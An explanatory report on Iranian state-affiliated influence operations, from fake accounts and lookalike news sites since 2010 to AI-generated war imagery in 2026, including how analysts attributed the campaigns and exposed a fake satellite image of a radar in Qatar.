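# Iranian state-affiliated AI influence operations during the 2026 US-Israel war on Iran

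## The war, the Iranian channels and the terms used to describe them

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fought back with missiles and drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Its state newspapers and embassies also posted pictures made with artificial intelligence (AI), and people working for Iranian state bodies ran social media accounts under the names of invented Americans and Scots. Researchers call these efforts influence operations, meaning organised attempts to shift a public's opinions or behaviour, usually by hiding who is speaking or by using misleading content. Iran had run them on social media since about 2010. By 2026 generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures or video on request, had made the material far quicker and cheaper to produce.

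Much of the false material about the war had no proven connection to Iran. Sympathisers and people earning money from clicks spread some of it, and nobody has established who was behind many of the accounts.

### The war from February to December 2026

The dates below, up to August, mostly follow *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. American outlets date the April ceasefire and the June memorandum a day earlier.

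- 28 February: The United States and Israel strike Iran. Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region.
- 3 March: The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects the regime, declares full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the passage for about a fifth of the world's oil.
- 8 March: Iran's Assembly of Experts names Khamenei's son Mojtaba as Supreme Leader.
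- 8 April: Iran and the United States agree to a two-week ceasefire. President Donald Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April, according to Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Iran War Update*.
- 13 April: After talks in Pakistan fail, the US Navy blockades Iranian ports.
- 18 June: The two governments sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate a final peace. It also ended the blockade and reopened the strait, as ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) recounts.
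- 8 July: Following Iranian attacks on merchant ships and American strikes in reply, Trump declares the ceasefire over. The blockade resumes on 14 July.
- 17 August: The 60 days run out with no agreement.

In early September the US military said it had destroyed three Iranian oil tankers in response to attempted missile attacks on its ships. The clashes had begun with American raids the week before, according to Al-Monitor's *US military strikes oil tankers as Iran vows tougher reprisals* (2026). Later reports disagree about the state of diplomacy. On 9 November, CNN's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that contacts had intensified. Nine days later, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described the talks as frozen.

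They had still not restarted on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The blockade continues, the two sides trade occasional strikes well below the intensity of March, and tankers near the strait are still being attacked. An American F-16 went down there on 4 December, and the US military's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft shot at it by mistake. Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman declined to claim that Iran had shot it down, in contrast to the invented victories of the spring.

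### Why verified pictures were scarce

Those inventions were hard to check because there was often nothing to compare them with. Iran's government had shut down the internet during mass protests in January 2026, and it did so again during the war, so most Iranians who saw a strike could not upload a video of it. But the government left some people connected. On 10 March its spokesperson promised access to "those who can carry our voice further", as Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The pictures that left Iran therefore came disproportionately from people the state had chosen. In April the House of Commons Library, the British Parliament's research service, warned in *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) that restricted internet and media access made casualties and individual events hard to verify.

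Israel also restricts pictures, through its military censor. This office within the armed forces can forbid news organisations to publish material it considers a danger to security. That typically includes the exact spot where an enemy missile lands, since a photograph can help the other side correct its aim. The restriction is much narrower than a national blackout, but it can cover where a missile fell and what it hit, which is what fake strike videos appear to show.

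Satellite photographs could have filled part of the gap, but commercial satellite companies limited those as well. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* cites Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the *Guardian*, as saying that the limits significantly delayed verification. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes AI-generated material from the first two weeks of the war that showed missiles hitting Tel Aviv, captured American special forces and a damaged US base in Bahrain. When the ordinary evidence is missing, it can take days to disprove a picture that someone can make in minutes.

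### The channels Iran uses

Iran's openly state-run outlets publish in Persian, Arabic and English. Press TV is the state broadcaster's English-language television channel, and the Supreme Leader appoints the broadcaster's head. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper, belongs to a religious propaganda organisation that also answers to the Supreme Leader. Fars, a news agency, calls itself independent, but outside researchers generally treat it as close to the IRGC. Recorded Future describes Tasnim, another news agency, as IRGC-controlled. A false picture posted by Press TV therefore comes from the state broadcaster, while one posted by Fars may reflect the IRGC more than the president's government.

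Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told Tuquero that these outlets mostly publish material that is pro-Iranian and hostile to the United States, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and only occasionally mix in disinformation.

Embassy accounts are the easiest for an investigator to attribute. They belong to the Foreign Ministry and carry its name, so whatever they post is an act of the Iranian state. But embassies also share other people's work, so an embassy's post doesn't establish who made a picture.

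Proxy outlets hide their backing. They present themselves as independent news sites or media collectives and repeat the regime's positions as their own. In 2024, for instance, an Iranian group that researchers named Storm-2035 ran four websites posing as American news outlets. Some proxies are hard to classify as either state operations or private businesses. Explosive Media, which makes Lego-style animated videos, says it is an independent student group, but one of its representatives told the BBC that the Iranian regime is a customer.

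A covert persona is an invented identity with a name, a photograph and a life story, and it may have accounts on several platforms. Linvill describes operators who create accounts by hand, join an online community, post about its members' interests, and only later use their following to promote Iran's position. Someone who followed such an account for its views on immigration may never have looked for news about Iran.

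Many other accounts repeat the regime's stories without any visible tie to it. Mahsa Alimardani, of the human rights organisation Witness, says it is hard to know whether their owners are sincere or under contract. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some apparently for money.

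### Propaganda, disinformation and influence operations

Propaganda is material that promotes a cause, whether or not it is true and whether or not its author is named. During the war, Iranian state media circulated "Khamenei Is Back", a cartoon in the style of Japanese animation in which Mojtaba Khamenei finds his dead father's ring in the rubble and sends missiles at Washington. Recorded Future sees it as an attempt to make up for the new leader's absence from public view. The cartoon is propaganda, although no viewer would mistake it for footage of a real event.

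Disinformation is false content that someone spreads knowing it is false. On the first day of the war, the *Tehran Times* posted an AI-generated image as proof that Iran had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. The image was indisputably false, but calling it disinformation also implies that someone at the newspaper knew it was false, which investigators can usually only infer.

An influence operation is defined by its organisation and purpose, and its content can be accurate. In March the Clemson hub identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that it linked to the IRGC. Their owners posed as Latina women in Texas and California and people from the British Isles, among others. The opinions they gave about Scottish independence were not false claims, but the accounts misled readers about who was giving them.

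Many of the experts disagree with the White House on this point. Trump said in March that Iran was a country "based on disinformation". Emerson Brooking, of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, answered that Iran's material is biased and covertly placed but "rarely wholly invented". Such material is hard to fact-check, because a fact-checker can catch a fake radar but has nothing to correct in a sincere-sounding post from a fictitious woman.

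### How investigators attribute an operation

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, together with the evidence for it and the confidence that evidence allows. Investigators rarely find a signed order, so they check whether several kinds of weaker evidence support the same conclusion.

Technical traces include the internet address someone logs in from, the phone number or device behind an account, and a website's registration and hosting. Platforms hold the best of this evidence. Meta, for example, can see that two accounts with different names share a phone, while a university researcher sees only what the accounts post. A platform's attribution can therefore be the best informed and also the hardest for anyone else to check.

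Outsiders rely more on behaviour and language. They look for accounts that post the same sentences within minutes of each other, post during Tehran office hours while claiming to live in Texas, or make mistakes typical of Persian speakers. They also look for supposedly Scottish accounts that stop posting whenever Iran's internet goes down, and for sudden changes of subject. After 28 February, the accounts in the Clemson network dropped their usual topics for pro-regime messages. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, a real person can also change the subject when a war starts.

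AI weakens some of this evidence. Recorded Future cites a 2025 study of hacking, according to which clues such as working weeks, holidays and language could disappear once AI writes the attackers' code. The study is about malicious software, but the point about language seems to apply directly to influence operations, because a language model can write fluent English for an operator who can't. AI also leaves its own traces. Cyabra, an Israeli company that looks for fake accounts, concluded that hundreds of videos of grieving American families and military funerals probably came from only two or three prompts, the instructions a user types into a generator. Companies that sell AI models can also sometimes read the operators' requests, a kind of evidence that hardly existed before.

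Still, evidence that accounts work together does not show who pays them. Two or three prompts suggest a single producer, but that could be a ministry, a contractor or an enthusiast. Iran claimed on 1 March to have hit the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, and the best-known fake of the first week, an AI-generated video of the ship in flames, circulated at the same time. Iran's claim does not establish who made the video.

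Careful analysts therefore distinguish between making content, commissioning it and merely spreading it. For the Lego-style videos, Recorded Future found no evidence that the state produces them directly. Its strongest evidence of a link to the state is that Tasnim and other state-aligned outlets repost them almost at once, and it judges that the government "very likely" co-opts or contracts with groups like Explosive Media. Intelligence analysts use "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" to express different degrees of probability, so a headline that changes "likely state-backed" to "Iranian" omits how confident the analysts were.

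The Trump administration closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center and an FBI task force, both of which had tracked foreign influence operations. Most public attributions in this war have come from technology companies, security firms, universities and non-profit groups. Some of these sell detection services, and some have political commitments on Iran. Their findings shouldn't be dismissed for that, but cases where more than one of them examined the same accounts are preferable.

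### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare how far influence operations reach. An analyst asks whether the content stayed on one platform or moved to several, and whether it stayed in one community or reached others. "Breakout" is the moment when people outside the original community pick up the content. The six categories are as follows.

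- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. Fake accounts that mostly like each other's posts belong here.
- Category Two: it either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any of them.
- Category Three: it appears on several platforms and breaks out into new communities on more than one.
- Category Four: it leaves social media, and mainstream news organisations repeat it as if it were genuine.
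- Category Five: a celebrity, politician or other person with a large following amplifies it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An operation's category on the breakout scale is based on how far its content spreads to new people, so an operator who uses AI to produce ten times as many posts does not move up unless new people share them. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the breakout scale* explains that the scale lets analysts assess an operation without measuring any change in its targets' behaviour. A high category therefore shows that content spread, but does not establish that it persuaded anyone.

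*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but fits some others poorly. A persona that spends two years winning the trust of a few hundred Scottish nationalists would score low throughout, even if it were doing exactly what its operators wanted. The paper also defines influence operations as at least partly covert, so an embassy's mockery of Trump under its own name would not count as one, even if millions of people watched it.

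## Iranian influence operations from 2010 to January 2026

In 2009, tens of thousands of Iranians protested against irregularities in the presidential election. Activists in what became known as the Green Movement used Twitter and other platforms, and the government came to see social media as a threat to its survival. It blocked Facebook and Twitter in Iran but began to use them abroad, at first through fake accounts and later through fake news sites, forged articles, stolen documents and AI-generated pictures.

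### The first fake accounts

Iran was running fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter as early as 2010, according to the Atlantic Council's *Iranian digital influence efforts* (2020), co-written by Emerson Brooking. Iranian officials believed that foreign broadcasters and governments were already waging a "soft war" against them. In 2011 the head of the state broadcaster claimed that there were seven "cyber battalions" with 8,400 members. The IRGC's Tehran headquarters did train thousands of people in social media strategy and graphic design.

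Early operations joined causes that already had supporters. One network, active from 2010, ran Facebook pages with names like "Stop Killing Palestinian Children" and "Yemen Not Alone", which blended in with pages run by genuine activists. Facebook removed the network in January 2019. By then its accounts had about two million followers, according to *Iranian election interference* (2024) from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council lab where Brooking works. Someone who shared a post about civilian deaths in Yemen had little reason to ask who ran the page, and the post may well have been accurate.

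### Fake news sites

From about 2012 Iranian operators also built websites that looked like independent news outlets. Many of these sites obscured the source of state material, a technique that researchers compare to money laundering. On 20 August 2018, for example, a site called IUVM Press copied a message to Muslim pilgrims from Khamenei's official website. Another site, British Left, copied the text the same day and credited IUVM Press, with no mention of the Supreme Leader in the credit.

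DFRLab's *An Iranian Messaging Laundromat* (2018) traced chains of reposted articles by searching for identical passages. International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) Press regularly reposted Press TV articles within two hours, usually without naming the source. The union's own statute placed its headquarters in Tehran.

In November 2018, Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* used IUVM's content and registration details to identify more than 70 websites. The sites published in 16 languages for readers in 15 countries and had over half a million visitors a month. The social media accounts that promoted them had more than a million followers. One site, Nile Net Online, claimed to have offices on Tahrir Square in Cairo, but a newspaper seller and a policeman there had never heard of it. It listed 0123456789 as a telephone number. It copied its article calling Trump a "laughing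 stock" from one that an Iranian state television network had published earlier the same day.

The Israeli security company ClearSky counted at least 98 fake outlets aimed at more than 28 countries and regions. Its *Global Iranian Disinformation Operation* concludes that Iran "reached and influenced" hundreds of thousands of readers, possibly millions, but visitor numbers can only show reach. Nimmo, then at DFRLab, was less impressed and said the operation relied on "quantity, not quality", although it had stayed undetected for years, as Israel Hayom's *Iran's global propaganda operation growing wider, study finds* reported.

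AWDnews had only around 12,000 visitors a month when Reuters looked at it, but a false story it published in 2016 prompted Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, to warn Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. He learned that the story came from an Iranian operation when Reuters contacted him two years later. The incident rates at least Category Five on the Breakout Scale.

The American security company FireEye first publicly exposed this activity in August 2018. *Suspected Iranian Influence Operation* (2018) centred on Liberty Front Press, a site that posed as a group of independent American journalists. The site's registration email also appeared in advertisements for website designers in Tehran, and most of its Twitter accounts were linked to phone numbers with Iran's country code. In July 2018 one of those accounts was renamed "Berniecrats" and began to support Senator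 Bernie Sanders, though it had earlier promoted an article that called him "an accessory to terror at the Gaza border". Around the same time, someone switched the account's menus from English to Persian.

FireEye had only moderate confidence that the operators were Iranian, because influence operations are designed to look like something else. Facebook, which could see more, removed 652 pages, groups and accounts. *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2018) linked the Liberty Front Press network to Iranian state media through website registrations, related internet addresses and shared page administrators. Quest 4 Truth, a supposedly independent organisation in the network, was tied to Press TV. Reuters could not establish whether the government ran the wider set of websites.

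Liberty Front Press and its sister pages on Facebook had about 155,000 followers. Two months later Facebook removed a network of only 82 pages, groups and accounts, whose pages had about 1.02 million followers. The people behind them mostly posed as ordinary Americans and posted about race, immigration and their opposition to Trump. They spent less than $100 on advertising. Posing as a fellow citizen could apparently attract a much larger following than posing as a news organisation. Facebook traced the network to Iran and found some overlap with the August accounts. However, Gleicher (2018), in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*, reported no tie to the government.

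A later FireEye investigation found accounts that impersonated candidates in the 2018 American elections, including the Republican Marla Livengood, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Iran Campaign Spread Fake News During Mid-Terms*.

### Endless Mayfly and the disappearing article

The operation that researchers named Endless Mayfly forged articles to look as if they came from real publications. *Burned After Reading* (2019), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, follows the operation from April 2016 to November 2018 and describes its five-step method.

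1. The operators created Twitter personas, mostly supposed journalists, students and activists.
2. They registered web addresses that were almost identical to those of real outlets and copied the outlets' design. One address replaced the "g" in Bloomberg with a "q".
3. On these copies they published false stories, often mixed with true facts.
4. The personas promoted the stories, publicly or in private messages to journalists.
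5. Once a story had spread, the operators deleted it and redirected the link to the genuine outlet.

Because of the last step, anyone who later clicked the link reached a real newspaper's website. The forged page was gone, but screenshots and posts about it remained.

In June 2017 the operators used a copy of the Swiss news site *The Local* to claim that six Arab countries had asked FIFA to strip Qatar of the 2022 World Cup. Reuters reported the story as true, and *Haaretz*, the *Jerusalem Post* and others repeated it before Reuters withdrew its report. One of the personas, "Tariq Shammari", then wrote about the story in BuzzFeed's section for reader contributions, citing the forged article and adding that Reuters had covered it.

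The operators later began approaching individuals. In November 2018 a persona called Mona A. Rahman sent Ali Al-Ahmed, a Washington-based critic of the Saudi government, a fake article presented as the work of Harvard's Belfer Center. It claimed that a former head of Israeli intelligence had alleged that Israel's defence minister lost his job for being a Russian agent. Al-Ahmed noticed that the web address ended in .net instead of the real centre's .org. "Mona" had also typed a Persian letter while chatting in Arabic.

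Citizen Lab found 135 forged articles, 72 lookalike web addresses and 11 personas, whose names also appeared on 160 articles on other websites. The 44 shortened links that the researchers could measure received only 21,686 clicks in all, about three-quarters of them on three links. But the FIFA story reached Category Four on the Breakout Scale when Reuters repeated it. Another forgery, about Saudi money for Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, reached Category Five when the French politician Marion Maréchal-Le Pen tweeted a link to it.

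Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that Iran or an Iran-aligned group was responsible for Endless Mayfly. The stories suited Iran's interests, and just over half of the headlines mentioned Saudi Arabia. Websites in the IUVM cluster republished the stories, but the researchers found no shared registration details or internet addresses connecting those websites to Endless Mayfly. The evidence therefore supports describing the operation as Iran-aligned, but does not establish that a government body ran it.

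### Brooking's distinction between biased and invented content

Brooking holds that Iranian content is usually biased and covertly placed but rarely wholly invented. Endless Mayfly is the obvious counterexample, but the Atlantic Council paper treats it as a tiny and unusually sophisticated part of Iran's influence operations. By January 2020 Facebook had identified 766 Iranian pages with 5.4 million followers, and Twitter had identified 7,896 accounts that had posted about 8.5 million messages. The paper argues that most of what these pages and accounts published resembled Iran's open propaganda.

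One example is a site called BLMNews, which used the language of the Black Lives Matter movement and carried the news about race in America that its readers would expect. It mixed in a surprising number of stories about American sanctions and the charitable work of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports.

Brooking contrasts Iranian operators with Russian ones, who often support both sides of an argument and spread false stories to make people doubt that anything is true. Iranian operators usually support one side, loudly, because they want to persuade people. Twitter activity attributed to Iran rose most sharply in mid-2015, during the American debate over the nuclear agreement with Iran, and in mid-2018, around the time Trump withdrew from it.

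A government that treats all pro-Iranian opinion as disinformation can easily end up accusing its own citizens of spreading it. In 2018 the State Department's Global Engagement Center launched the Iran Disinformation Project to expose Tehran's falsehoods. Tuquero recounts that the project was shelved the next year, after its Twitter account had attacked journalists, activists and academics.

Brooking's view is persuasive as a description of volume, though DFRLab could not translate every language that Iran used. It is less useful for judging which items mattered. Asif's nuclear warning and Reuters' withdrawn story both began with fabrications, so the rare fabrications may have had more effect than the routine propaganda.

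### Few responses from Arab readers

The largest academic study of these operations found that most of the material met with silence. Elswah and Alimardani (2021), in *Propaganda Chimera*, analysed more than 9.3 million tweets posted between 2008 and 2020. The tweets came from datasets that Twitter had released about accounts it attributed to state-backed operations. (An account can be older than its use by Iran. One Endless Mayfly persona had an account dating from 2010, several years before the operation is known to have started.)

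Elswah and Alimardani found that Iranian operations mainly targeted the Arab world, despite the attention paid to those aimed at the United States. More than 86% of the Arabic tweets received no interactions. They propose the term "perception information operations" (perception IOs) for campaigns whose power comes from a reputation for dangerous meddling. On this account, Iran benefits when foreigners believe it can manipulate them, even if hardly anyone reads the tweets.

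The engagement figure is strong evidence that Iran had not built a large Arabic following on Twitter. It is weaker evidence that the tweets failed to persuade people, since people can read a tweet without responding, and many ordinary tweets also get no response. The data also cover only accounts that Twitter had caught. A tweet could also serve mainly to send readers to a website. IUVM Press was one of the sites shared most in Arabic by suspended accounts, according to Oxford Internet Institute work that Citizen Lab cites.

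The networks that platforms found later were smaller. According to the 2024 DFRLab analysis, Meta had observed by 2022 that Iranian operations were trying to reach fewer people and focusing on particular groups. The change coincided with American sanctions, seizures of web addresses and stricter enforcement by the platforms, but DFRLab does not claim that any of these caused it. A network of accounts posing as Scots, discovered in 2024, fits this pattern.

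### AI tools and stolen documents in 2023 and 2024

The pace of Iranian operations rose again after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Microsoft. That December an Iranian hacking group interrupted streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada with a broadcast presented by an AI-generated news anchor. The broadcast claimed to show Palestinians whom Israel had injured and killed. The use of an AI-generated anchor was new, but the group reached its viewers by hacking the streaming services.

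Storm-2035, the group behind the four imitation American news sites of 2024, put AI to more practical use, repackaging articles from legitimate outlets on some of its sites. IUVM Press had copied articles in 2018, and DFRLab could expose the copying by searching for matching sentences. Rewritten text defeats that search, so AI helped the operators hide their copying as well as save labour.

In the most serious Iranian operation of the 2024 election, the IRGC hacked Trump's campaign and tried to pass the stolen material to journalists. The operation did not need AI or a false story. In September 2024, the US Justice Department announced charges against three people it described as IRGC cyber actors. The indictment is an accusation, but its attribution is unusually specific because it names individuals and commits prosecutors to a case they may have to prove in court.

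In 2019, Iranian hackers had already tried to break into email accounts linked to Trump's re-election campaign. Hacking can supply genuine documents, which fact-checkers cannot expose as forgeries. A journalist who receives them has to decide whether the public interest justifies publishing what a foreign military stole. The operators of Endless Mayfly had also approached journalists privately, but a reporter could discover the fraud by checking their web addresses.

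### The downed F-35 of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, expected the usual old photographs with new captions. It found none on the first day, because people in Tehran were posting so many genuine pictures. AI-generated images appeared within about a day, after Iran had fired missiles in return.

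The most persistent false claim was that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighter jets. State television broadcast a picture of supposed wreckage. Factnameh's *The First AI War* lists its errors: the Star of David was in the wrong place, the proportions were unrealistic, and the grass around the crash site was undamaged. A detection tool estimated a 98% probability that the picture was AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the visible errors support this result.

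Officials and state media repeated the claim for weeks before state television withdrew it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Max Lesser thinks such content is meant to strengthen public confidence in Iran's defences, which would make Iranians an important part of the audience.

The state-affiliated *Tehran Times* posted a video of a ruined city under the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of imaginary destruction. The newspaper left the video online even after users had attached a correction. Press TV also published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv, but soon deleted it.

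Brooking's description does not fit these cases well, because the pictures were wholly invented and state outlets published them under their own names. It still fits the covert networks on which he based it. In wartime, however, the state's open channels had become a source of outright fabrication, and with AI they no longer needed an old photograph to start from.

Iran's opponents also used deception. Factnameh found an AI-generated video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel", and Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) exposed a covert, most likely Israeli campaign against the Iranian government.

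### The protests of January 2026

Alimardani considers Iran's own population the most consistent target of its information operations, particularly during unrest. During several waves of protests, including those of January 2026, the authorities ran campaigns to discredit protesters and falsely claimed that foreigners had instigated the unrest. The internet shutdown silenced many of the people who could have contradicted them.

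Pro-government accounts have often worked by making their own side look popular. Earlier research by Stanford Iranian Studies on Persian-language Twitter found that coordinated accounts mainly promoted one another and like-minded users. Only 0.5% of pro-government users' replies went to dissidents. Their main effect was to increase like and retweet counts.

In late January 2026 Golden Owl, a group that investigates using publicly available data, said it had found a much larger network aimed at influencing opinion abroad. It examined nearly 8,000 account records on X and identified more than 7,500 separate accounts. About 500 produced messages, and more than 2,500 others reposted them in bulk. The accounts praised the IRGC and attacked opposition movements, especially supporters of the exiled Pahlavi family, which ruled Iran until 1979. Some promoted separatists or fringe opposition groups,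 apparently to divide the government's opponents. Many gave their location as the United States, Britain or Germany.

Golden Owl argued that the accounts were coordinated, citing synchronised messages, bursts of new accounts around major events, and the volume of reposting. More than a quarter of the accounts were created after 7 October 2023. These are reasonable but not conclusive signs that many of the accounts were working together.

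The evidence for control by the state is weaker. Golden Owl noted that the accounts stayed active while Iran's internet was down, and suggested that their operators either had privileged access or worked from abroad. Yet investigators of other networks have treated silence during a shutdown as a sign of Iranian operators. Both readings can be right, because only some operators have protected connections. But one would also expect a genuine supporter of the government living in Germany to keep posting during a shutdown.

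Iran International, a London-based Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, brought the findings to a wider public in *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026). Golden Owl told the broadcaster that the results were reproducible and that some of the datasets were available for others to verify. The article cites no outside researcher who had done so, and Golden Owl called on the platforms to investigate. Based on the evidence Golden Owl described, the accounts were pro-government and many were probably coordinated, but their connection to the Iranian state is an inference.

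## Tehran Times and the fake satellite image of a US radar in Qatar

The *Tehran Times* is openly affiliated with the Iranian state. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the newspaper posted two satellite pictures on X under the words "Before vs. after". It claimed, "An American radar in Qatar was completely destroyed today in an Iranian drone strike." The "before" picture was a genuine photograph of a naval base in Bahrain, taken a year earlier. Someone had used an AI tool to turn it into the "after" picture.

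Iran did attack a radar in Qatar, and genuine satellite photographs show that the attack damaged it. The fake picture that the Tehran Times used to illustrate the attack showed a base in another country.

### The post and how far it spread

In a separate post that day, without a picture, the *Tehran Times* relayed an IRGC announcement that Iran had completely destroyed a radar with a range of 5,000 kilometres (Thompson, 2026, *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*). The satellite pictures appeared to prove the IRGC's claim.

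It is not clear who made the fake. Israel365 News, a partisan site, traces it to an X account called "Legitimate Targets", based in Austria, but doesn't explain how it knows. Apparently the same pair of pictures was also on Facebook on 28 February, without a caption.

Iran also struck the Bahrain base that day, and the forger may have meant to show that attack, which would explain the wrong location. The newspaper, or an account it copied, could then have attached the picture to the IRGC's claim about Qatar. If so, the newspaper was careless but did not forge anything itself. This is a guess, and its staff may have known the picture was fake.

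The post had more than 950,000 views by 29 March, according to *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), a fact-check by the German broadcaster DW. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by Dawn, said the picture had "millions of views" as it spread in several languages. The figures are compatible because DW counted views of one post, while AFP apparently included copies. Both figures measure reach and presumably include some people who already knew the picture was fake. Its spread across platforms and languages probably puts it in Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

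A month after the post appeared, DW mentioned no correction or removal. If Tehran Times left the picture up, it did the same as with its "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video of June 2025.

### How analysts exposed the picture

The first fact-check appeared on the day of the post and required only free tools. In *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, Schenk (2026) examined the Facebook copy for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Others repeated and extended his work over the following month.

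1. They identified the place. The "before" picture matches Google's satellite imagery of the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Manama, Bahrain, which was enough to disprove the caption. DW dates the original to 10 February 2025. Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, dated it to 2 February, according to Lahiri (2026), in *Iran’s state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*.
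2. They compared the two pictures. Schenk laid one over the other, using the buildings in the bottom left corner to align them, and found the same vehicles in exactly the same places. The BBC's verification team counted three such vehicles, as UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online* recounts.
3. They looked for changes that an explosion could not cause. In the "after" picture, two extra structures stand on a nearly flat roof, the buildings at the top have new shapes, and the solar panels are different.
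4. They examined the damage. ImageWhisperer, a tool for detecting AI-generated pictures, flagged debris that repeated itself and damage that did not fit the way such equipment is built.
5. They compared the fake with genuine photographs of the base after the attack. The *New York Times* had published pictures from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus, which showed real damage that differed in its details.

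Schenk's argument depends on combining the second and third checks. New structures alone could be the result of construction between two genuine photographs taken years apart, but the vehicles would have moved in that time. If the buildings have changed shape and the cars are still in the same places, the picture is very hard to explain except as an edit.

The satellite companies contributed mainly through their photographs, but a company can also check a suspect picture against its own archive. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures circulated of the passenger terminal on fire. Vantor, one of the largest commercial providers, checked them against its own imagery, which helped confirm that they were fake.

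### The SynthID watermark

Further evidence came from SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. When a Google tool generates or edits a picture, it slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Summers (2026) ran the "after" picture through the detector for the Australian news agency AAP and reported in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* that Google AI had produced "all or part" of it. BBC Verify also found the watermark.

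A watermark is better evidence than the score from an ordinary detection tool, which estimates from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. ImageWhisperer, for example, gave only a 73% probability that AI made a supposed satellite picture of burning Qatari oil fields, even though the picture had the visible logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in its corner.

Because the detector's result refers to "all or part" of an image, a genuine photograph sharpened with a Google tool might produce the same result. The detector also does not show who used the tool, what they asked for or whether they meant to deceive anyone. Analysts still needed the original photograph to show that the damage in the *Tehran Times* picture was invented.

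The absence of a SynthID watermark proves much less than its presence. A forger may use another company's generator or no AI at all, and heavy editing may make a watermark unreadable. Brady Africk, a researcher who works with publicly available data, told AFP that some of the fake satellite pictures in circulation looked like manual edits, with signs of damage pasted onto a real photograph.

### Why satellite pictures make persuasive fakes

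Most people find it harder to spot a fake satellite image than a fake photograph of a face or street, because they have seen few satellite images and have little idea what a bombed building looks like from orbit. Symeon Papadopoulos, an AI researcher at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice."

Africk also points out that people overestimate how hard it is to fake a satellite image because they know that taking one is difficult. A forger can copy a real image from Google Earth and ask an AI tool to add the damage. Most of the result is then accurate, and a reader who looked up the Bahrain base would have found the same streets and roofs.

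People also trust satellite pictures because honest investigators have used them well. Hagin told AFP that open-source intelligence (OSINT), investigation from publicly available material, offered a way around wartime censorship and that "disinformation agents" now prey on it. DW found an X account that used stolen logos to pose as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery. The account posted a picture of a Qatari refinery on fire. All the explosions in it were at almost the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume of smoke several times.

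Wartime limits on commercial satellite pictures can't explain the early success of the *Tehran Times* picture, because none were in place on 28 February. AFP was still using high-resolution photographs from 5 March, before American companies restricted them, according to The Times of Israel's *At least 25 Iranian attacks have targeted US sites in Middle East*. Planet Labs then imposed a 14-day delay and later withheld everything taken after 8 March. A free year-old picture was enough to expose the fake, but nobody outside the governments involved could see the real radar on the evening of 28 February.

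### The damage to the real radars

The radar in the IRGC's announcement is an AN/FPS-132, a fixed radar at Umm Dahal in Qatar that detects ballistic missiles in flight. It is a large building with three circular antenna faces and looks nothing like the base in Bahrain. On 3 March Thompson, who was examining a different fake of the same radar, found no confirmation from officials or in satellite images that Iran had hit it.

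A Planet Labs photograph taken the same day confirmed the damage. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) reports that Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified debris from the radar's northeastern face and water from firefighting. Qatar's defence ministry acknowledged that the radar had been a target, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*. In April, Al Jazeera published photographs of burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist (2026) cautions that these do not show whether the radar still partly works or how long repairs would take.

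The IRGC was therefore right that Iran had hit the radar, but nobody has shown that it was "completely destroyed", and its other two faces may have survived. Calling the radar "American" is also imprecise, because an American company built it but Qatar owns it. The sale was reportedly worth $1.1 billion.

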